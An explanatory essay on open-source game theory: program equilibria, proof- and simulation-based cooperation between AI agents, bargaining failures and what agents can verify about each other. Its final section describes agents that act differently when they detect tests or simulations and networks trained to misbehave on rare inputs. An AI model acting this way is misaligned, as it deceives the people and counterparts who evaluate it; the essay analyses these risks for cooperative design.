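# Bargaining over fair outcomes between AI agents that can inspect one another

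## What changes when AI agents can read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies agents that can read one another's decision rules before they act. These agents may be programs or institutions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a company can read another company's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code. The idea applies almost literally to AI agents. Software already trades shares and bids for advertising space on behalf of different owners, and an owner can publish the code that makes the decisions.

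If an AI agent can verify another's promise by reading its code, the promise doesn't need a court to enforce it. This solves all or much of the problem of trust. But the agents still have to choose an agreement, and if they disagree about what split is fair, they can still end up with nothing, even when each could commit to any of the possible deals.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and the fallback outcome

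A payoff is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. It includes everything the agent cares about, so if breaking a promise damages its reputation, the payoff already reflects that damage. When an outcome depends on chance, the agent uses the average payoff, weighted by probability. Different agents' payoffs have no natural common scale.

The standard example of a failure to cooperate is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives this version. Two strangers, A and B, choose at the same time whether to give the other $3 (cooperate) or take $1 for themselves (defect). They play once, and each cares only about their own money. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

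| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player that cooperates alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, but it is not an equilibrium, since either player could get 4 by defecting alone.

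The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither agent can be made better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not on the frontier, because both players do better at (3, 3). The other three cells are on it. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair, as (4, 0) is, since it leaves one player with nothing. The fallback outcome, or disagreement point, is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. In this game the natural fallback is (1, 1), the result when each player looks after itself.

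Talking beforehand does not help much. If A and B both promise to cooperate, their promises do not change the payoffs, and each still gains by breaking its word. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, treats this as a problem of credibility, meaning whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says.

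### The program game

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) approached the problem using an observation that goes back to John von Neumann's early work on computer design: a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare.

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move. If A submits program p and B submits program q, A's move is p(q), B's move is q(p), and the original game's payoff table gives the payoffs. Both programs must halt and output a move on any input. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a small language without loops.

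A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by replacing only its own. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of moves.

Tennenholtz's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text equals its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that McAfee had found the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If B submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so A's program defects and B earns at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does A.

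In the ordinary game, B can get 4 by switching to defection while A's move stays the same. In the program game, A's program reads B's program as input, so when B changes its program to defect, A's move changes too and B does not get the 4.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but not certain. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that defect against everyone are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that cooperation at (3, 3) is only one of many outcomes that programs can sustain in equilibrium.

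Code-matching produces cooperation only when the two programs are exact copies. If A's and B's programmers both write the program above, but B's programmer leaves an extra space in one line, the files differ, both programs defect, and each owner gets 1. A stray comment has the same effect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and so does writing one program in Python and the other in C++. The programs also defect against each other if one programmer writes the same rule with the clauses reversed ("if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate").

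Owners who can talk in advance might agree to use identical program text. That is harder when owners write their programs at different times, or when the agents do far more than play one small game. A list of acceptable programs covers only the programs someone thought to include. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect a population of code-matchers to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

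Looser checks on the text can instead accept programs that defect. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. The winner, as far as Oesterheld remembers, contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues describe one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call the same rule DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and limit the search to strings of up to k characters, checking whether each one is a valid proof. A program can search for such proofs because a formal system such as Peano arithmetic,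 the usual axioms for whole numbers, can describe how any computer program runs.

FairBot handles simple opponents easily. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a short proof of that cooperation exists. It defects against a program that always defects, because the claim that the program will cooperate is false and so has no proof. The limit k must be large enough, however. Ten characters are too few to prove anything about an opponent, but Critch and colleagues think a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, are ample for opponents this simple.

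FairBot is never exploited, meaning it never cooperates while the other program defects. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates. If the formal system proves only true statements, the other program does cooperate, so the outcome in which FairBot's owner gets 0 and the opponent gets 4 cannot occur.

This guarantee covers only the code that the agents show each other. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons. Unless someone verifies that a program's output controls the robot's finger, the robot may press a different button from the one the program selects. Agents may also see only part of each other's code, a case that Duclaux and colleagues model.

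The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet. A's program will cooperate if it can prove that B's cooperates, and B's will cooperate if it can prove that A's does. Each proof seems to depend on the other, so the natural guess is that both searches reach their limit without finding a proof and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95% guessed defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

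They were wrong, because both programs cooperate if the limit is large enough. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

A sound system cannot prove □P → P for every statement P, even though doing so would only amount to trusting its own proofs. If it could, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including the false ones. But the condition does hold for two FairBots when P is the statement "both programs cooperate", because of how FairBots are written.

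1. Suppose that a proof of P exists. With a few more lines it becomes a proof that A's program cooperates, and likewise a proof that B's program does.
2. These are the proofs that the two programs are looking for, so both searches succeed.
3. Each program then cooperates, as its code dictates, and P is true.
4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 goes beyond the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry out the same reasoning. It therefore proves □P → P.
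5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

No agent has to move first. A proof that the agents will cooperate would cause them to do so, and that conditional fact is enough to secure their cooperation.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence Ψ, constructed to be equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one, and combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. So if Ψ has a proof, P has one too. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, then P, so it follows that if Ψ has a proof, then P. That statement is equivalent to Ψ, so this reasoning proves Ψ. Ψ therefore has a proof, and P follows.

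The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* gives an easier argument, based on a suggestion by James Payor, for readers who can follow these steps but still find them unconvincing. In this argument, a player betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates. A player is fair if it defects only when it cannot rule out betrayal by its opponent. A fair player never betrays anyone, because it cooperates once it has ruled out betrayal, and a proof that its opponent cooperates does rule it out. Two players who each know that the other is fair can therefore rule out betrayal, and both cooperate. This definition of a fair player describes the same players as FairBot's rule, although proving this requires Löb's theorem again.

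The outcome depends on whether a program looks for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues also consider the mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that two copies of CUPOD with large limits defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier.

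Duclaux and colleagues have since shown that when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and turns every valid proof in their formal system into another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects. In the table above, this outcome gives 0 to the owner of CUPOD, the friendlier-looking program. A designer should write a program that defects by default and cooperates only when it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

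Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. Any program that replaces one of them either cooperates and gets at most 3, or defects and gets at most 1, because the remaining FairBot won't cooperate with a program that defects against it. Unlike code-matchers, FairBots can cooperate even if they differ in wording, programming language and, within limits, the formal system they use for their proofs.

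Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with idealised agents that have no limit on proof length. Critch supplied the version of Löb's theorem that real programs need, in which the search covers only proofs up to a given length and so always stops. The two programs can have different limits as long as both limits are large enough. How large they must be is an open question, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists among problems for mathematicians. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Searching for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order would take absurdly long, but Critch and colleagues remark that a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

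A more serious practical worry is that an agent may be unable to analyse its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. FairBot defects against any opponent it cannot analyse, even a cooperative one.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would have earned it 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

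Whether PrudentBot is wise to defect against an unconditional cooperator depends on who wrote the cooperator. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines an opponent who picks a program at random from a family. The first program cooperates with everyone, the second cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first, and so on. PrudentBot gains by defecting against the first program, but other members of the family then defect against it. If nobody designed the cooperator with strategy in mind, PrudentBot can exploit it without losing cooperation elsewhere.

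### Cooperation by simulation

A program can run the other program to see what it will do, instead of proving it. The obvious version runs the opponent and copies its move. If agents A and B both use this version, neither program finishes, because A's runs B's, which runs A's, and so on.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simple fix. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent, with its own code as the opponent's input, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but at every level there is a chance ε that the chain stops. It therefore stops with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or 99 if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so the actual move is also to cooperate. Oesterheld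 compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

With the payoffs in the table, an opponent that always defects earns 4 when the program cooperates blindly, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 3ε, which is no more than the 3 it would get by cooperating if ε is at most 2/3, the bound in Oesterheld's 2022 note. A designer would choose a far smaller ε, because the owner loses out whenever the program cooperates blindly with a defector, but a smaller ε also makes the chain of simulations longer.

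Simulation has one large advantage over proof, because a program can run a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse. But simulation works badly with more than two players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is small, that is nearly two, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having the programs use shared random numbers to choose the simulation depth in advance, then pass a smaller depth to every program they simulate.

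Owners who choose different methods can still cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the simulating program and the proof-searching ones cooperate with each other, except under one combination of settings in which PrudentBot requires too much certainty of the simulator. For example, when DUPOC meets the simulator, the simulator either cooperates or copies DUPOC, so anyone who reads its code can prove that it will cooperate if DUPOC does. DUPOC will cooperate if there is a proof that the simulator does. This is the same circular dependence as before, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate. Code-matching, however, ends in defection against all the other programs.

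This helps designers who have never met, but the result is for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where "cooperate" is a single move that both sides can identify.

### Two agents and a data centre

Most agreements leave more to decide. Suppose agents A and B run computing jobs for two different companies in a shared data centre. They can agree on one of three arrangements, or fail to agree.

| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
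|---|---|---|
| A's jobs always come first | 10 | 0 |
| A shared schedule | 8 | 6 |
| B's jobs always come first | 0 | 8 |
| No agreement (the fallback outcome) | 0 | 0 |

The agents may also agree on a lottery over the arrangements. For instance, a fair coin toss between the shared schedule and priority for B is worth 4 to A and 7 to B on average.

With lotteries, the Pareto frontier consists of two line segments that meet at the shared schedule, (8, 6). A gives up 2 and B gains 6 in moving from (10, 0) to the shared schedule, while going on to (0, 8) takes another 8 from A and gives B only 2 more. Other lotteries are below the frontier. For example, a coin toss between priority for A and priority for B gives (5, 4), so both agents would prefer the shared schedule.

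The table's payoffs can't be compared between agents, so 8 for A and 6 for B under the shared schedule doesn't mean that A does better than B. Multiplying every number in B's column by ten would raise B's payoff to 60 but still describe the same preferences.

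## Why agents that can cooperate must still agree on a split

Suppose A and B, the two agents in the data centre, can read each other's code and cannot break promises. They still have to agree on a schedule. Each would prefer a lottery that favours its own jobs, but would accept one that favours the other's jobs rather than have no agreement.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, follows John Nash and Thomas Schelling in defining a bargaining problem as a situation where several self-enforcing agreements are better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma, as usually told, is a problem of trust, since both players would gladly accept the mutual cooperation outcome (3, 3).

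To tell a trust problem from a bargaining problem, imagine a perfect court that enforces any contract the two sides sign. If they would then sign the same contract, the problem was trust. If they would still argue about the terms, they have a bargaining problem, and perhaps a trust problem too. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws a similar line in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. More capable agents may find better ways to commit to a deal they all want, but greater capability would not obviously end a dispute over which deal to make.

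### What programs can enforce

Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs programs can reach in equilibrium. In Cooper and colleagues' statement of this folk theorem, a program equilibrium can produce a pair of payoffs if and only if the pair meets two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some pair of strategies produces them, where each player may randomise. Each player must also get at least as much as it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.

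Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, but each agent in the data centre can guarantee itself only 0, because the other can refuse every arrangement.

The proof uses a longer version of the code-matching program. Its text contains each player's agreed strategy and a punishment strategy for limiting each player to its secure amount. Each program plays its owner's agreed strategy if the two texts match, and otherwise punishes the other player. A player who submits a different program therefore gets no more than its secure amount, and the agreement gives it at least that much. No equilibrium can give a player less than its secure amount, because the player could switch to a program that ignores its opponent and secures that amount by itself.

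In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a similar result for two-player games with more general conditional commitments. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other, instead of comparing code, can sustain almost the whole range of outcomes if they share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that comparing code can.

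The range includes some very lopsided deals. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, one such deal has B always cooperate and A cooperate with probability 1/3. A then averages 3⅔ and B averages 1. If either owner submits a different program, the other program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. So this deal is a program equilibrium, just as (3, 3) is, and so is the deal with the roles reversed.

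In the data centre, any of the three arrangements can be an equilibrium between the programs, and so can failing to agree. A lottery between arrangements can also be an equilibrium if both programs see the same coin toss. If each program used its own coin, they would sometimes name different arrangements and get nothing.

For a designer, then, the folk theorem amounts to a long list of agreements that code can hold in place, with no ranking.

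### Stag hunts and pubs

Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, explains the difficulty through two other games. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. If both hunt the stag, neither wants to switch. The same is true if both hunt rabbits, because a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the hunters agree that hunting the stag together is the better one.

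Demski argues that most apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are stag hunts, because something usually makes cooperation enforceable. The players may meet again, care about their reputations, sign contracts or know how the other thinks, with readable source code as the extreme case. The program game fits the stag hunt pattern, since Duclaux and colleagues find both a cooperative equilibrium and one in which everyone defects.

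Readable code reduces the hunter's risk. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, but FairBot never cooperates alone, so its owner gets a payoff of at least 1.

Demski thinks that there are usually several stags, that each suits some hunters better than others, and that everyone has to chase the same one. If there were only one stag, there would be little left to solve. Demski's pub game isolates the problem of choosing between stags. Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub but must choose separately where to go. Alice likes the Xavier twice as much as the Yggdrasil, and Bob has the opposite preference. Each values an evening together ten times as much as an evening alone. In each payoff pair, Alice's payoff comes first.

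| | Bob goes to the Xavier | Bob goes to the Yggdrasil |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to the Xavier** | 20, 10 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice goes to the Yggdrasil** | 1, 1 | 10, 20 |

Nobody has a reason to cheat here. If Bob expects Alice at the Xavier, he gets 10 by going there and only 2 by going anywhere else. But if each goes to their own favourite and hopes the other will give way, both get 2.

Both outcomes in which they meet are equilibria and lie on the Pareto frontier. The game also has an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, going to their own favourite with probability 19/27, or about 70%. They then miss each other more than half the time and average 7⅓ each, which is less than either would get by letting the other pick the pub.

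A player who can enforce a deal can also hold out for more than an even share. Demski's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Alice will cooperate in two thirds of the rounds but insists that Bob cooperate in all of them. If he ever defects, she will defect forever, a strategy called a grim trigger.

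- Alice averages 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2⅓.
- Bob averages 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1⅓.

Demski calls this extortion, but Bob still does better by accepting, since he would get only 1 by refusing. Alice can't demand much more, because if she cooperated in fewer than half the rounds, Bob would average less than 1 and would rather defect.

Now suppose Bob makes the same demand in reverse. Each sees the other fall short, both defect for the rest of the game, and both end up with about 1 per round. Either would have been better off accepting the other's unfair deal.

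Because this game is symmetrical, it is easy to say that full cooperation is fair and that Alice is exploiting Bob. Demski notes that real disputes are rarely so symmetrical. In the data centre, A and B could ask for different things, and each could sincerely think its own request is fair.

Demski supports the "most" in the title with an argument rather than a count of cases. One reader tested the claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma and judged that it held for four, including climate negotiations and the nuclear arms race. The exception was advertising by rival companies, which are generally not allowed to talk to each other about cutting back. Another reader objected that repetition does not always make cooperation possible, because players who know when the last round will come have reason to defect from the start. That objection doesn't apply to programs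 that read each other, because they can cooperate in a game played once.

### Two programs with different agreements

The same failure is easy to write in code. Suppose each program in the data centre either names one arrangement or refuses, and an arrangement takes effect only if both programs name it. A's owner writes a version of FairBot that names "A's jobs first" if it finds a proof that B's program will name it too, and otherwise refuses. B's owner writes the same program for "B's jobs first". A's program never names B's arrangement, so there is no proof for B's program to find, and vice versa. Both programs refuse, and the payoffs are (0, 0).

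Neither program has a bug. Each would sustain its agreement with a partner programmed for the same one. The pair is also a program equilibrium, because if A's owner alone switched to a program that accepts "B's jobs first", A would still get 0, and the same is true for B's owner. Both therefore get 0, although the shared schedule would have given them 8 and 6.

Less greedy owners can also end up with nothing. Suppose A's program accepts only the shared schedule, worth (8, 6), and B's accepts only a coin toss between the shared schedule and priority for B, worth (4, 7) on average. The programs again fail to agree. This time the pair is not an equilibrium, since either owner would have done better by accepting the other's terms, with A getting 4 or B getting 6. But the owners learn this only after submitting their programs.

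DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call it miscoordination when each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the strategies together do not form one.

A sensible owner might still risk a failure to agree. In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time for the people they act for, their principals. Each principal has a favourite slot, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. An assistant's program could accept the other principal's favourite slot when the opponent's code names that slot unconditionally, and insist on its own principal's favourite against every other opponent.

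Suppose a principal expects to meet either that program or a stubborn one that always names its own favourite. Submitting stubborn code earns 3 if the other program gives way and 0 if it is also stubborn. Code that always names the other side's favourite earns 1 either way. Stubborn code therefore earns more on average if the chance that the other program gives way is more than one in three. If both principals think it is, both submit stubborn code and the meeting never happens.

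### Enforcing a deal and reaching one

Wei Dai (2008) treats enforcement and bargaining as separate costs in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message that compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but find it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interest. Dai suggests that merging may be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a third AI to act for both.

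A merger solves the enforcement problem because only one agent remains. But before handing over their resources, A and B would still have to agree on what the joint AI should do. If A wants it to run the shared schedule and B wants it to toss the coin, they have the same disagreement they would have without a merger.

Conditions that make a deal easier to enforce can also make it slower to reach. In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals, and each holds out until one of them concedes. They then have to keep to the deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Holding out makes sense only when both deals are enforceable, because the states have no reason to bargain seriously if neither is, and nothing to argue about if only one is.

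Suppose that a deal is worth 1 a year in total, and that state 1 gets x under the deal it prefers and y under the other. While they hold out, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a rate r. If neither concedes at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

If two states must choose between a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split, and each loses 0.2 a year during the dispute, the average delay is 4 years at a discount rate of 10% a year and 8 years at 5%. More patient states hold out longer because they have more to gain from winning the better deal and lose less by waiting for it. Their patience also makes cooperation enforceable in a repeated game.

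This trade-off doesn't carry over exactly to programs that read each other, because they rely on their code rather than on patience to enforce deals. Fearon's other point still applies, since once readable code makes several deals enforceable, each side has a reason to hold out for the one it likes best.

### Would very capable agents reach the same answer?

One reply is that only crude programs would fail in these ways. Agents clever enough to bargain over anything important would all work out the best way to bargain, realise that the others had done so too, and make compatible demands.

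DiGiovanni's 2023 post gives several reasons to doubt this. Agents may have to bargain over high stakes long before they are perfect reasoners. Two agents that accept the same decision theory may still start from different prior beliefs, model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because a policy's success depends on which other agents it meets.

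The data centre example illustrates this last reason. Suppose that everyone A has dealt with would accept the shared schedule, and that 95% would also accept a coin toss between the shared schedule and priority for A, which is worth 9 to A. By insisting on the coin toss, A has averaged 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, which is more than the 8 it would get from the shared schedule. B has a similar history with the coin toss it prefers, which is worth 7 to B, so it has averaged 0.95 × 7 = 6.65 instead of 6. Both have drawn the right conclusion from accurate data, but when they meet, each insists on its own coin toss and both get nothing.

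Some agents may be similar enough to avoid this problem. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, thinks it more realistic that rational agents fall into clusters, and that they predict each other well within a cluster but less well across clusters. In the 2023 post, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and does not expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, because more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The optimistic reply may therefore be right about most encounters, but it is a poor basis for confidence if your agent will meet agents that strangers built and trained.

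### Why stability does not predict behaviour

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni goes further and objects to how researchers use the idea of equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable once the agents reach it, but that doesn't mean they will reach it. Meeting at the Xavier is an equilibrium of the pub game, but knowing this does not help Alice guess where Bob is going tonight.

AI agents could choose from a huge range of conditional programs, so they are likely to be unsure which ones they will face. They may also have reasons to stay unsure. DiGiovanni considers three ways Bob might try to ensure his demands are compatible with Alice's.

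If Bob reads Alice's program before choosing his own, he can avoid any clash. But Alice can anticipate this and write her program to demand more if Bob looked first, because an agent that looks first probably plans to adapt. Bob then has to choose between a safer but worse deal and a gamble on a better one, and he may prefer to commit without looking. This is the incentive behind commitment races, in which each agent tries to commit before learning what the other has done.

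Bob submits his program without looking at Alice's. It starts with the demand he prefers and lowers it only if the two demands are incompatible. But Alice can also write a clause that demands more from any program that backs down this way.

Bob relies on Alice to reason as he does. This works if they follow the same procedure, but they may differ in any of the ways described above.

DiGiovanni claims only that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, not that agents are bound to clash or that risking a harmful conflict is rational.

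The main defence of equilibrium is that agents that watch each other for long enough should learn to predict each other accurately, and some formal results show play approaching equilibrium this way. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's record comes from other situations, often with lower stakes, and that its beliefs about others have changed since, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from that record to a new and more important negotiation. This reply seems strong for rare, high-stakes deals between strangers, but weaker for agents that trade with the same partners every day under stable rules, where equilibrium may be a reasonable forecast.

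DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) therefore drops the assumption. The agents can make partial commitments and choose whether to look at each other's, until each knows which program the other has chosen. Then they bargain. If they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource, each does what it had planned to do if there was no deal. To predict the result, you have to know what the agents believed about each other when they committed and how their programs respond to incompatible demands.

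DiGiovanni asks for the same detail in place of stock explanations such as "Bob doesn't want to be exploited". What Bob expects to happen if he gives way, and why he expects it, matters more. In the meeting example, a principal's expectations can change which program they submit. A principal who thinks the other program has a 40% chance of giving way expects 1.2 from stubborn code and submits it. At 25%, the same principal expects only 0.75 from stubborn code, so they name the other side's slot and get a certain 1.

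## Establishing what each agent can verify about the other

In the examples so far, each side receives the other's program as a short, complete text, and that text is what runs. Either assumption can fail for an agent built on a neural network. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and its owner can show one set of weights and run another. A designer therefore has to know what a counterpart could check about the designer's agent, and how much to trust what that agent can check about the counterpart.

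### What there is to read

Weights are the closest thing a neural network has to source code. A counterpart that has them can run the network on any input, so it could use the simulating programs described earlier. Understanding the network is much harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, warn that a network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate. Size also makes this difficult, because for two networks to read each other in full, at least one must take in as many parameters as it has itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that most successful networks are instead far larger than their inputs. A dishonest owner could also train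 a network to bargain fairly except on some rare input that nobody is likely to try.

An owner might instead publish a written specification of how the agent should bargain. A counterpart can verify that the owner published the document, and can complain later if the agent departs from it. But a document doesn't control a neural network the way code controls a computer, and training may fail to produce the behaviour described, even if the owner is sincere.

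The owner can also move the decision from the network to a small program that anyone can read in full. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a similar modular design, in which players expose the code for their strategy and keep the rest private. The proof-based programs could then work on the exposed part. The program can still make the wrong decision if its input is wrong. Suppose A's program in the data centre accepts any arrangement worth at least 7 to A, and a network supplies the payoffs. The shared schedule is actually worth 8 to A. If the network outputs 5, the program rejects the schedule, even though the code B inspected ran exactly as written.

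In a black-box test, one agent sends the other trial offers and records the answers. This verifies only those answers. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can behave differently on every input outside the test set, so testing deters bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell a real negotiation from a test. They link this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against the same problem in their simulating programs by hiding from each copy how deep it is in a chain of simulations, because a program that knew its depth could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game.

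Sometimes an agent knows only which company or model family the other comes from. It may be able to guess the other's general habits from this, but it learns little about the instructions or extra training the other's owner added.

In all these cases, the owner may run a different program from the one inspected, which would make even a perfect reading worthless. DiGiovanni and Clifton name this as a practical obstacle to their own scheme, which requires an agent to show that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

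### When inspection adds nothing

Duclaux and colleagues give a precise condition under which inspecting the other agent makes no difference. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. It depends on the program the opponent actually submitted but may not identify that program.

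Player A has *undetectable deviations* if A can always change its move without changing what B believes about A. More exactly, for any program A might submit, any belief that program might receive about B, and any move A might make, there is another program that gives B the same belief about A and makes that move when it receives that belief about B.

If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose the programs are in equilibrium but A has a better reply to B's move than the one it is making. A could submit a lookalike program that makes the better reply. B's program would receive the same belief and make the same move, so A would gain, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Each player must therefore already be making a best reply. Conversely, two programs that always make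 their Nash equilibrium moves stay in equilibrium whatever they observe.

If agents can't detect changes in each other's programs, mutual defection is the only outcome left in the Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot protects its owner by responding to such changes, so it can't protect its owner when it can't detect them.

The condition is demanding because every group of programs that look alike must contain at least one program for each available move. When both agents read each other's complete code, every program looks different, so neither agent can deviate undetected.

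The theorem has a milder effect on the data centre. If both agents name the shared schedule, neither gains by naming something else, so this is a Nash equilibrium even without inspection. The same is true of the other two arrangements. The agents do lose the ability to make an offer depend on how the other side bargains. If A can substitute a lookalike program that would treat B unfairly, B can't reserve its best terms for programs that would treat it fairly.

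### How much transparency cooperation needs

Most real cases fall between having the other agent's full code and having no information about it. Duclaux and colleagues explored this range with eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets −1. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the first Prisoner's Dilemma table, so the incentives are the same.

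| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
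| DUPOC | Defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect |

The researchers enumerated every equilibrium under full transparency, including those in which players pick programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they both cooperate with probability 11/18 and average 1.5 each. In the third, they always defect and get 0.

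DUPOC is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9. It deters defection. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, for an average of 2, the same as a cooperator earns. If the mixture contained any less DUPOC, DefectBot would earn more than a cooperator.

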